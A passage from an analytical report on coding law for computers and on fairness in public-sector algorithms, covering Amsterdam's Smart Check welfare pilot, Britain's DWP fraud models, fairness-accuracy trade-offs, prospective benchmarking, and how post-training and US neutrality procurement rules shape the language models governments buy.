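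Coders first define basic statements that can be true or false, such as "the person owns the copyright", then combine them into rules. In the first week, the three assistants coded exceptions to copyright without speaking to each other. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on basic statements before coding the sections on ownership and infringement.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeated the exercise with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh. Researchers trained the students in a standard method for breaking up sentences and monitored their work on ownership and infringement, then left them to code the exceptions independently. The table shows how much different coders' work overlapped, both as submitted and after researchers reconciled differences in wording and form.

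| | Three research assistants | Two groups of students |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions, coded independently: basic statements | 4%, then 40% | 47%, then 58% |
| Exceptions, coded independently: rules | 0%, then 17% | 18%, then 38% |
| Ownership and infringement, with help: basic statements | 58%, then 85% | 89%, then 98% |
| Ownership and infringement, with help: rules | 1%, then 39% | 87%, then 97% |

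The zero overstates the coders' disagreement. One coder might write "if A or B, then C", while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". These give the same answer in every case but count as different rules. Comparing the finished programs' answers on the same disputes, as the speeding experiment in effect did, would have been more informative.

Help from colleagues or trainers seems to have made a large difference, but the experiments can't show how large. In both experiments, the coders had help with ownership and infringement but worked alone on the exceptions. The exceptions depend on vague ideas such as fairness, so they may simply be harder to code. There were also very few coders. And two groups that learned the same method from the same trainers could agree and both be wrong.

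Some of the disagreements could affect a real case. The Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether copying for research or study is fair. One of the three assistants coded these as ordinary facts rather than as matters the decision-maker must consider. A program built on that version could skip a legal requirement, and its users would have no reason to suspect it.

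### Can language models do the coding?

Computer scientists have had the most success with law that consists largely of calculations, and tax law is the standard example. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for such law, where the terms are well defined and officials do not normally have to exercise judgement. Mistakes can be serious even in this kind of law. Because of faulty software for French military pay, some families were paid three cents and others learned years later that they owed the state huge sums.

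Language models could greatly reduce the work of turning legal rules into code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) has a model translate statutory provisions into Python code while preserving the hierarchy of sections and the references between them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) separates the writing of rules from their application. A frontier model drafts rules from the statute, receives structured criticism and revises them until their quality stops changing. An ordinary program then applies the finished rules the same way every time.

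This second step removes one source of error, since a language model that answers each case directly might misapply a chain of exceptions. But *Confidently Wrong* acknowledges that getting a model to reliably write rules that capture what the legislature intended is harder, and it does not claim to have solved that problem. It also withholds the thresholds and scoring criteria behind its revisions, so outsiders cannot repeat the procedure.

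Coded rules are also hard to test. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found that earlier researchers had mostly compared coded rules with the agency's own software, a calculator or other coded versions, which misses any error that both sides share. The paper instead tests rules against sources such as company disclosures and insurers' decisions, using the version of the law in force on the date of each case. One test covers ten versions of the law. This is a better check, especially for law that changes often, although insurers may have misread a provision for years before a court corrects them.

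Models are improving quickly and may soon make fewer mistakes than human coders. But even a perfect coder has to choose between the two readings of "unless", and the statute may not settle which is correct. Models make coding inexpensive, so an agency could find these choices by having several different models code each provision and sending every disagreement to its lawyers. Agreement would be weaker evidence that there is no choice to make, because models trained on similar text may share the same assumptions.

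### A method for choosing between defensible versions

For trained models, Hanson and colleagues propose a five-stage method that accepts from the start that a legal duty can have several reasonable operationalisations:

1. Lawyers identify every duty that applies and decide how they think a court would interpret it. With engineers, they turn the duties into requirements for the system.
2. Lawyers and data scientists find one or more ways to build each requirement into the model, and choose a measure for judging the result.
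3. Data scientists train a model for each workable combination.
4. The team compares the models on every measure, including predictive performance.
5. The team chooses one model and writes a legal justification for the choice.

The third stage is necessary because nobody can reliably predict how the requirements will interact. A technique that protects privacy might also make the model less accurate, or less fair to women. Training all the versions makes it possible to compare these trade-offs using results rather than theory.

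Hanson and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary bank that wants to detect money laundering. They trained no models and made up plausible figures based on earlier research. The bank's team identifies five requirements:

| Requirement | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No sex discrimination | Delete gender from the data | Also adjust the model's outputs to bring the sexes closer together |
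| Use no more personal data than necessary | Stop adding cases once they hardly improve the model | Also blur personal details until each record matches at least six others |
| Prevent the model from counting as personal data itself | Do nothing, because the risk is mostly theoretical | Blur personal details in the same way |
| Make the model explainable | Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts | Random forest, which combines many decision trees |
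| Catch enough money laundering | Penalise missed cases more heavily | None |

The second and third requirements share a blurring technique, so the bank uses it for both or for neither. That leaves three choices with two options each, or eight combinations.

| Set | Outputs adjusted | Details blurred | Type of model | Laundering caught | Gender disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Logistic regression | 94% | 0.10 |
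| 2 | No | No | Random forest | 92% | 0.12 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Logistic regression | 93% | 0.11 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Random forest | 90% | 0.13 |
| 5 | Yes | No | Logistic regression | 92% | 0.10 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Random forest | 89% | 0.06 |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Logistic regression | 89% | 0.03 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Random forest | 86% | 0.07 |

The imaginary team picks Set 3. It catches almost as much laundering as Set 1 and protects privacy better. The team considers the gender disparity acceptable because some disparity is to be expected and unmeasured circumstances probably explain part of it, but recommends close monitoring. (The 2025 preprint calls the chosen model a random forest, although its own list of combinations makes Set 3 a logistic regression. Hanson and colleagues published the journal version in January 2026.)

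The choice is open to criticism. Set 7 differs from Set 3 only in how its outputs are adjusted, and its gender disparity is 0.03 instead of 0.11. Its flags are just as likely to be correct, but it would miss 110 of every 1,000 laundering transactions instead of 70. A customer who complained of discrimination would point to Set 7 as the less harmful alternative, and the bank would have to explain why catching the extra 40 justified the larger disparity. The bank might well have an answer, since its regulator can fine it or withdraw its licence if it misses too much laundering. But a public agency would need to base its answer on the public interest.

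The method leaves some rights outside the model. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to contest them. The bank deals with this by having a person decide whether to freeze an account, which works only if that person really makes the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. A score that an agency's staff nearly always follow could be treated the same way.

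The number of models also grows quickly. Ten requirements with two independent versions each would give 1,024 combinations. Hanson and colleagues allow the team to train only the most promising ones, but then people again make some of the choices before seeing any results.

### Technical standards for the EU AI Act

Every agency that follows such a method has to decide for itself which measures and values are good enough. Shay and colleagues suggested that a committee should set common standards for automated enforcement. Similarly, the European Commission has asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to translate the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI into technical standards. Their joint committee's work includes a standard on managing bias and another on the quality and governance of datasets, which would specify the data duties in Article 10.

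Following the standards is voluntary, but developers have a strong incentive to do so. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer can then point to the standard instead of arguing about what "sufficiently representative" data means.

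Work on the standards has run late, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Until the standards are ready, developers have to interpret Article 10 themselves, without any presumption that they comply.

Critics object that private committees will settle legal questions. National standards bodies send experts to these committees, many of whom work for companies that will have to comply. Civil society groups can take part, but few can afford to send someone to years of meetings. The members may know a lot about measuring errors but have no special authority to decide how many a minority should bear.

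How serious this is depends on what the standards contain. A standard that requires developers to measure error rates for each group, record the results and justify any gap would leave regulators and courts to decide whether the gap is lawful. A standard that set five percentage points as an acceptable gap would in practice make that decision for them. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard it finds inadequate, and it can write its own specifications if no suitable standards appear. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a system could meet every standard and still break equality law.

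Another objection used to be that the standards were hard to access, since standards bodies normally sell their documents. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that standards of this kind form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. People can therefore at least ask to read the definitions that affect them.

### Should the law stay open to argument?

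The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt has a more basic objection to exact specifications. She led COHUBICOL, a research project whose subjects include "Rules as Code", or drafting rules in a form computers can use. In her view, the openness of legal language protects citizens. Because people can read a written rule in more than one way, someone it harms can argue for a different reading, and a court can adopt that reading. Code applies one reading to everyone, often before anyone can object.

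This continues a tradition that Micklitz and colleagues trace to the American jurist Roscoe Pound, who warned more than a century ago against "mechanical jurisprudence". He thought that applying rules automatically would make the law rigid and unable to meet new social needs. Hans Kelsen went further and argued that a legal norm only ever sets a frame within which the person applying it has to choose.

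Micklitz and colleagues point out that much of tax and social security law consists of detailed calculations, which legislators designed to leave officials little discretion long before agencies had computers. A claimant can't persuade a clerk to read the number 10,000 differently, so people lose very little when a program applies such rules correctly. But Micklitz and colleagues add that a strict rule can exclude someone whose need is exactly what the statute was meant to address, and that an official or a court can sometimes use the statute's purpose to help that person. A program therefore needs some way to pass such cases to a human.

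The other reply is that people can contest an explicit specification, sometimes more easily than a human judgement. A caseworker who distrusts an applicant may never write down why. In the *Hoctor* case, the agency had written that fences must be eight feet high, so its opponent had a precise number to attack. The bank's table of eight models would also give a complainant evidence that no individual official could provide.

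Australia's Robodebt scheme gives some support to both sides. Its software estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and the government used the results to claim that they owed money. The method can be stated in one sentence, and it is easy to see why it was wrong for someone who had worked for only half the year. Yet it remained in use for years, because the people it affected had to disprove the debts themselves. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this method was unlawful. By then it had raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and it later agreed to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

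An exact rule therefore protects people only if they can find out about it and get someone with authority to reconsider it, ideally before the harm is done. In remarks that Robohub reported, the law professor Harry Surden drew a similar lesson from the automatic removal of videos over copyright. He thought appealing should be as easy as the removal itself. Hartzog and colleagues propose that an agency automating one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement in another. For example, if the benefit office lets a model choose whom to investigate, it could require a caseworker to hear the claimant before stopping any payments.

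Machine learning seems to remove the need to define a term like "good cause". An office could train a model on 20,000 past decisions about good cause, and the model might well predict caseworkers' decisions better than any definition would. Micklitz and colleagues raise the related question of whether algorithms are unsuited to such judgements, or whether people are unable to make them by following instructions.

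But the office would still have adopted a definition, spread across the labels and thousands of parameters. If caseworkers had usually rejected childcare problems as an excuse, the model would reject them too. A claimant could argue that the statute does not allow a written rule to exclude childcare, but to make the same argument against the trained model, they would first have to show that the pattern existed, which would take access to many other people's cases. Hildebrandt's objection is therefore stronger against a norm that a model has learned from past decisions than against one that officials have written down.

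## What happened when public bodies trained systems to be fair?

Amsterdam wrote down its fairness norm before it used a model on real welfare applications. The city decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on every group, chose the false positive share as its measure and changed the training data to meet it. Few public bodies have done as much. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam also gave journalists its code, documents and error counts, so outsiders can examine what went wrong in unusual detail.

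### Building Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a system called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a real problem, and less bias than its staff showed. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

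The developers picked an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. It used 15 facts, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city also left out postcodes because they could be proxies for ethnic background.

The city originally included age as a variable, but dropped it and cut the number of variables after talking to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications are fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

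The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases because they looked suspicious, so more than half were labelled "investigation worthy". In everyday work, staff flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective interpretation.

### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured which applicants its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model.

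| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model, test | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, test | Nearly equal | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

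The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city corrected this by giving Western applicants more weight among the training cases that deserved investigation and less weight among the rest. The developers corrected only for nationality.

On the test data this worked. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as one would expect from the impossibility result. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse by comparison under the new one. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

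The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the city's entry in the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee decided whether the application deserved investigation, a colleague carried out any investigation, and a third employee made the decision on the benefit.

The results were bad on almost every measure. The city investigated more people than before, its investigations found problems about as often as under the old process, and the nationality bias was now against Dutch people. The project team wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

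### Why did the bias reverse?

The extra investigations are the easier part to explain. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike. An application that scored exactly 0.56, the city's threshold, would then have a true probability *p* given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

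which makes *p* about 9%. The city would have been opening files on people with roughly a one in eleven chance of a problem. (The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share could be higher.) The error counts fit this account, because the pilot produced many more wrong flags relative to missed cases than the earlier tests had. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

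A low threshold does not explain why the errors fell disproportionately on Dutch applicants and women. A higher threshold might have narrowed or widened those gaps. The city would have to use the individual scores to recount the errors at several thresholds to find out, because the published counts cover only one.

Another possible cause is a change in the people applying. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did nothing wrong, so a model can satisfy the city's norm in one population and break it in another even if it treats innocent people the same way in both. The first model's error figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the underlying data deserved investigation. With those proportions, equal false positive shares require a false positive rate 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants,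 because a smaller share of them are innocent. If the same model were used on a population where only 10% of each group deserved investigation, the non-Dutch false positive share would be 1.3 times the Dutch one.

So a drop in the number of faulty applications alone should have brought the old bias back, but the pilot showed the opposite. The population may have changed in some other way, such as in the kind of Dutch people who applied. The city could check this by comparing the 15 facts across the two periods.

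Chance is also a plausible explanation. If half of the 1,600 applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.6, so chance alone could have produced it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of error of 4.6, which is harder to attribute to chance. This explanation is the easiest to test because Lighthouse Reports published the counts. The test should account for the number of groups examined, since with eight groups, an apparent bias in at least one is fairly likely to arise by chance.

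The correction may also never have been stable, because reweighting balances the training data but does not guarantee the same balance among new applicants. The counts cover the model before and after reweighting, so the two versions can be compared on the same cases to see what reweighting changed. This comparison would be weaker for the pilot, because applications that only the old version would have flagged may never have been thoroughly checked. If they were not, nobody knows whether the flag would have been right.

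The employees who judged the flags may also have influenced the pilot's result. The groups with more wrong flags were Dutch applicants and women, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often under the old process. This may be a coincidence. But a flag counted as wrong when an employee decided that the application did not deserve investigation. If employees were quicker to clear Dutch applicants and women, the model would seem biased against them even if its scores were not. Experts also judged the flags in the first test, which had the opposite result, so this is only a suspicion. A second employee could help settle it by judging a sample of the files without seeing the first verdict.

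### Auditing a model through totals

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them on its own computers. The journalists received only counts of the people in each group whom the model rightly or wrongly flagged, and of those it rightly or wrongly did not flag. The counts covered eight groupings, including sex, Dutch citizenship and parenthood, in the training, test and pilot data.

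Lighthouse Reports thinks this kind of remote access could become a template for auditing public algorithms, and it is certainly better than a supplier's questionnaire. But the auditors had to trust that the city's numbers were real, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were much the same. An agency that expects an audit should save the exact data and code behind every figure it publishes.

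Totals by group also hide how a model treats people who belong to more than one group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migration background could still treat migrant women unfairly. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants cannot show whether it did. The auditors would have to ask for figures on that combination specifically, and in a pilot of 1,600 people such subgroups would soon become too small to reveal much.

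### The British model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept its model running despite similar findings. The model scores the fraud risk of requests for an advance on the first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It sends the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

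The next year, DWP published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model refers requests from each group, and how often those referrals are correct, with the same rates for a larger comparison group. A referral counts as correct if the employee refuses the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
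|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | Everyone else | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(For people over 65 the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

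DWP considers a result good when both numbers are above 1 or both are below 1, because the model then refers a group more often if it finds more fraud there, or less often if it finds less. The model passed this test for couples and people who reported an illness, but failed it for non-UK nationals and the older age groups, whom it referred more often without being right more often. The department decided to retrain the model but saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using it in the meantime.

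Amsterdam's measure gives a harsher verdict. Let *a* be the referral ratio, *b* the ratio for correct referrals and *q* the share of the comparison group's referrals that are correct. The false positive share in the group, relative to the comparison group, is

$$a\times\frac{1-bq}{1-q}$$

For non-UK nationals *b* is slightly below 1, so the result is at least 2.27 whatever the value of *q*. This means that, relative to their numbers, non-UK nationals face more than twice as many wrong referrals as UK nationals. In Amsterdam, the developers had gone back to work on their model over a gap of 30%. The formula also casts doubt on one of the "good" results. If more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants are correct, couples face more wrong referrals than single people, even though the model refers couples less often.

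A wrong referral harms people less here than in Amsterdam. The median delay for an approved request was one day, and the employee sees neither the score nor the fact that a model made the referral. That helps to justify a looser standard, but the case would be more convincing if the department had measured more. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, and there are no figures for race or sex.

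The benefits of the model also look small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's then permanent secretary, puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department pays 1.4 million advances a year, worth £0.8 billion. It argues that its controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud indirectly. It estimates the remaining fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million a year, a range too wide to show how much any one control contributes.

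Outsiders can check little of this. In its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often it is used. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

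### A new trial for Universal Credit reviews

The consequences will be more serious if DWP extends machine learning from advances to the benefit itself. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The answer depends on the word "investigation", since the advances model does refer requests to employees for review.

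A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claimants receive the right amount. The department said that employees would make all decisions and that some of the model's criteria had to stay secret. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

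The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error, so most people go through a review that finds no error. It also objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures show the same pattern for age and nationality, but the opposite for people who report an illness, though not everyone in that group is legally disabled, and vice versa.

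The review programme has struggled to show that targeting claims finds more errors than choosing them at random. At an earlier hearing, described in Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*, an MP pointed out that targeted reviews were finding errors in about 30% of claims, the same as random sampling. An official replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. The new trial could test this if the department keeps something to compare the model with.

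### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Agencies may hesitate to make a model fairer because they expect to catch less fraud or help fewer people in need. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani tested this in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021). They used data from education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, in settings where an agency could take on only a limited number of people or cases. They set a separate cut-off for each group, rather than taking the highest scores overall, so that the model found the same share of true cases in every group. Disparities shrank substantially and accuracy among those selected hardly changed. This held for programmes of different sizes, for protected groups of different sizes and over time.

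The result makes sense when scores are finely graded. A correction swaps people just above the cut-off in one group for people just below it in another. If their risks are 31% and 29%, each swap reduces the expected number of correct selections by 0.02. The loss was much larger for the benefit office in the earlier example, because its model had only coarse bands and each swap replaced someone at 50% risk with someone at 20%. An agency can therefore estimate the loss in advance by looking at the scores near its cut-off.

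Later work supports the method more clearly than the claim that it involves no trade-off. Cruz and Hardt found that group cut-offs match or beat other corrections, but this doesn't establish how large a trade-off any correction requires. McConvey and colleagues had less success with a supplier's model. Experiments by Ionescu and colleagues also suggest that a small average loss can hide a larger one for the group the correction was supposed to help.

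All of these tests used past or simulated data. Amsterdam's correction also seemed to have little downside at that stage, and the city's problems began when new people applied. Rodolfa and colleagues mostly studied programmes that offer help, where the main worry is missing someone who needs it. Their finding is less certain to apply to fraud investigations, where the worry is wrongly flagging someone.

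### Keeping some cases for people to decide

Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias before the pilot, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model then fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. The city's register entry may explain the difference, since it describes staff checking applications the model had already flagged. The city could learn little from such checks about which applicants the staff would have picked themselves.

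The city could still compare the pilot with the caseworkers' earlier record, but if both the applicants and the screening method had changed, nobody could tell which caused a different result. When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, without knowing whether the model had been any worse than the caseworkers over the same months.

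*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) proposes a simple way to avoid this, called prospective benchmarking. Whenever an agency introduces a model, it sets aside a random sample of new cases for people to decide in the usual way, without the model. Because the cases are assigned at random, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the model. For a random set of disability cases, for example, the US Social Security Administration could switch off its tool for finding mistakes in draft decisions. The agency had evaluated another reform by comparing offices that volunteered with offices that refused, and Engstrom and Ho point out that better managers might explain the difference.

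The reserved cases also show whether staff who work with the model have begun to approve whatever it suggests, and they help preserve the skills needed to do the job without it. They provide new training data as the population changes. An agency that buys a model can use them to set a standard for the supplier without seeing any code. Engstrom and Ho prefer reserving cases to creating an oversight board, which would take up scarce expert time and might lack good information about how a tool performs.

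Human decisions can be wrong, however, so they are only a benchmark. When the model and the caseworkers disagree about an applicant, finding out who was right requires investigating some people whom neither of them suspected. DWP does a version of this for advances. It mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests into the pile that employees review, and calculates that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample would. (DWP says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it draws the same fraction of each, because a half-and-half mix could never give a ratio above 2.) This shows that the model finds fraud more often than random selection would, but not that it does better than experienced staff choosing for themselves.

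It is also odd that Schofield told Parliament the department has no formal random programme for measuring how many advance requests are fraudulent, because a random sample of both kinds of request should give at least a rough answer.

Benchmarking would not have quickly shown Amsterdam whether the model or its caseworkers were more biased. If the city had split its 1,600 applications evenly between them, and each had wrongly flagged about 10% of people, it could have measured the overall difference in their error rates to within about 3 percentage points. To learn which was more biased against women, it would have had to compare the gap between women and men under the model with the same gap under caseworkers. With about 400 women and 400 men in each group, the margin of error would have been about 6 points. Reducing that to 2 points would have taken nearly 14,000 applications, or a little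 over two years at the pilot's pace.

Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will benchmark unprompted, since officials would rather advertise successes than discover failures. They cite Sunnyvale, California, which the Clinton administration held up as an example of government by measurement. When the city's performance index fell, it changed the index's weights, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the index. They suggest that Congress or the president could require benchmarking, that Congress could tell courts to defer more to agencies that benchmark, or that courts could treat adopting a model without benchmarking as arbitrary.

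DWP's new trial would be a good place to start. The department could divide a batch of Universal Credit reviews at random between claims picked by the model, claims picked by staff using the present method and claims chosen at random. If around a fifth of reviews find an error, about 1,400 reviews of each kind would be enough to measure differences in that rate to within 3 percentage points. The department would need many more reviews to compare nationalities or age groups, and more claimants would have to answer the equality questions before it could compare results by race.

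## Who sets the norms of language models that governments buy?

When Amsterdam disliked its model's errors, it changed the training data and retrained the model. An agency that buys a language model can rarely do that, because the supplier has already settled in post-training how the model handles a political question or conflicting evidence. The agency can still test the results and set conditions in the contract. Since 2025 the US government has used contracts to demand political neutrality.

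### From a written principle to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. For the next stage, called post-training, developers write the principles they want the model to follow, either as instructions for the people who judge its answers or as a longer document, sometimes called a constitution. They may also write example answers for the model to imitate.

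Next, judges see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one that fits the principles better. The judges were originally people, but in Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model makes many of the comparisons. The model also criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and developers train it on the improved versions.

The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judges' choices. It gives each answer a number *r*, usually fitted so that

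$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

As Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, points out, this step compresses accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into a single number. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If this training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer becomes

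$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before this stage, and a smaller β allows larger changes.

Suppose people ask a benefit office's chatbot whether a recent cut in benefits was justified. Before training, the chatbot is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of the judges think the first is more neutral. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, training makes the first answer about 58 times as likely as the second, so the chatbot gives it 98% of the time, even though only 60% of the judges thought it more neutral. The choice of judges can therefore matter as much as the wording of the principle, and the supplier decides both.

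The office can still write instructions telling the chatbot to be neutral. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) accept that such text can change a model's behaviour without retraining. But they point out that training also shapes how the model responds to the text, so the effect of the office's instructions depends largely on the supplier's earlier training.

### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

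In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office, OMB, explained how to apply them in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a partisan speech when someone asks for one. Because the ban covers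 only intentional judgements, it does not apply to a slant that a model picks up unnoticed from its training text.

The memorandum applies to every language model an agency buys, whatever its use, except in national security systems, where OMB encourages but does not require agencies to follow it. OMB recognises that the principles matter more in some uses than in others. For example, truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

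Agencies must request four things from every supplier: its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. If an agency needs more assurance, it can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the supplier's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output filters block, and bias test results. It can also ask about any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy another government.

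This longer list does not specifically mention the principles the supplier gave its judges, the judges' instructions or a sample of their comparisons. These would best show what the supplier meant by neutrality. But the items on the list are only examples, so an agency could ask for this material too.

OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Not having the weights is probably a smaller obstacle to judging neutrality than it sounds, because an agency can learn a lot by asking the model questions. Researchers with the weights could run the model privately and study its internal workings, but they couldn't find a political opinion just by reading the numbers.

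New contracts must address compliance with the principles. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Agencies should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### How could an agency test for neutrality?

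One of the tests OMB suggests uses matched prompts on political topics. An agency might ask a model for help with speeches for and against the same tax, then compare how often it helps with each side. If the model helps with about 90% of requests on each side, roughly 770 requests per side are enough to measure the difference to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Running this test is far easier than testing a fraud model, because the agency can generate the answers in minutes and doesn't have to investigate anyone.

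Choosing the prompts and the measure is difficult. Suppose the agency tests a model on 200 factual claims, 100 popular with each of two parties, and 20 of the first party's claims and 30 of the second's are false. A perfectly accurate model contradicts the first party 20 times and the second 30 times. An auditor who expects it to contradict both parties equally often would call it biased, but the model could meet that expectation only by accepting false claims or rejecting true ones. Someone has to decide what counts as equal treatment, as with the base rates in a fraud model. OMB's two principles do not settle this, although the instruction to prioritise accuracy suggests that truth should come first.

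Many political questions also have no factual answer. A model could respond to a question about abortion by presenting both main positions, refusing to answer, or answering from the user's stated point of view. Each could count as neutral, and a supplier that trains its model for one will do badly on a test that requires another.

### One contract clause in three versions

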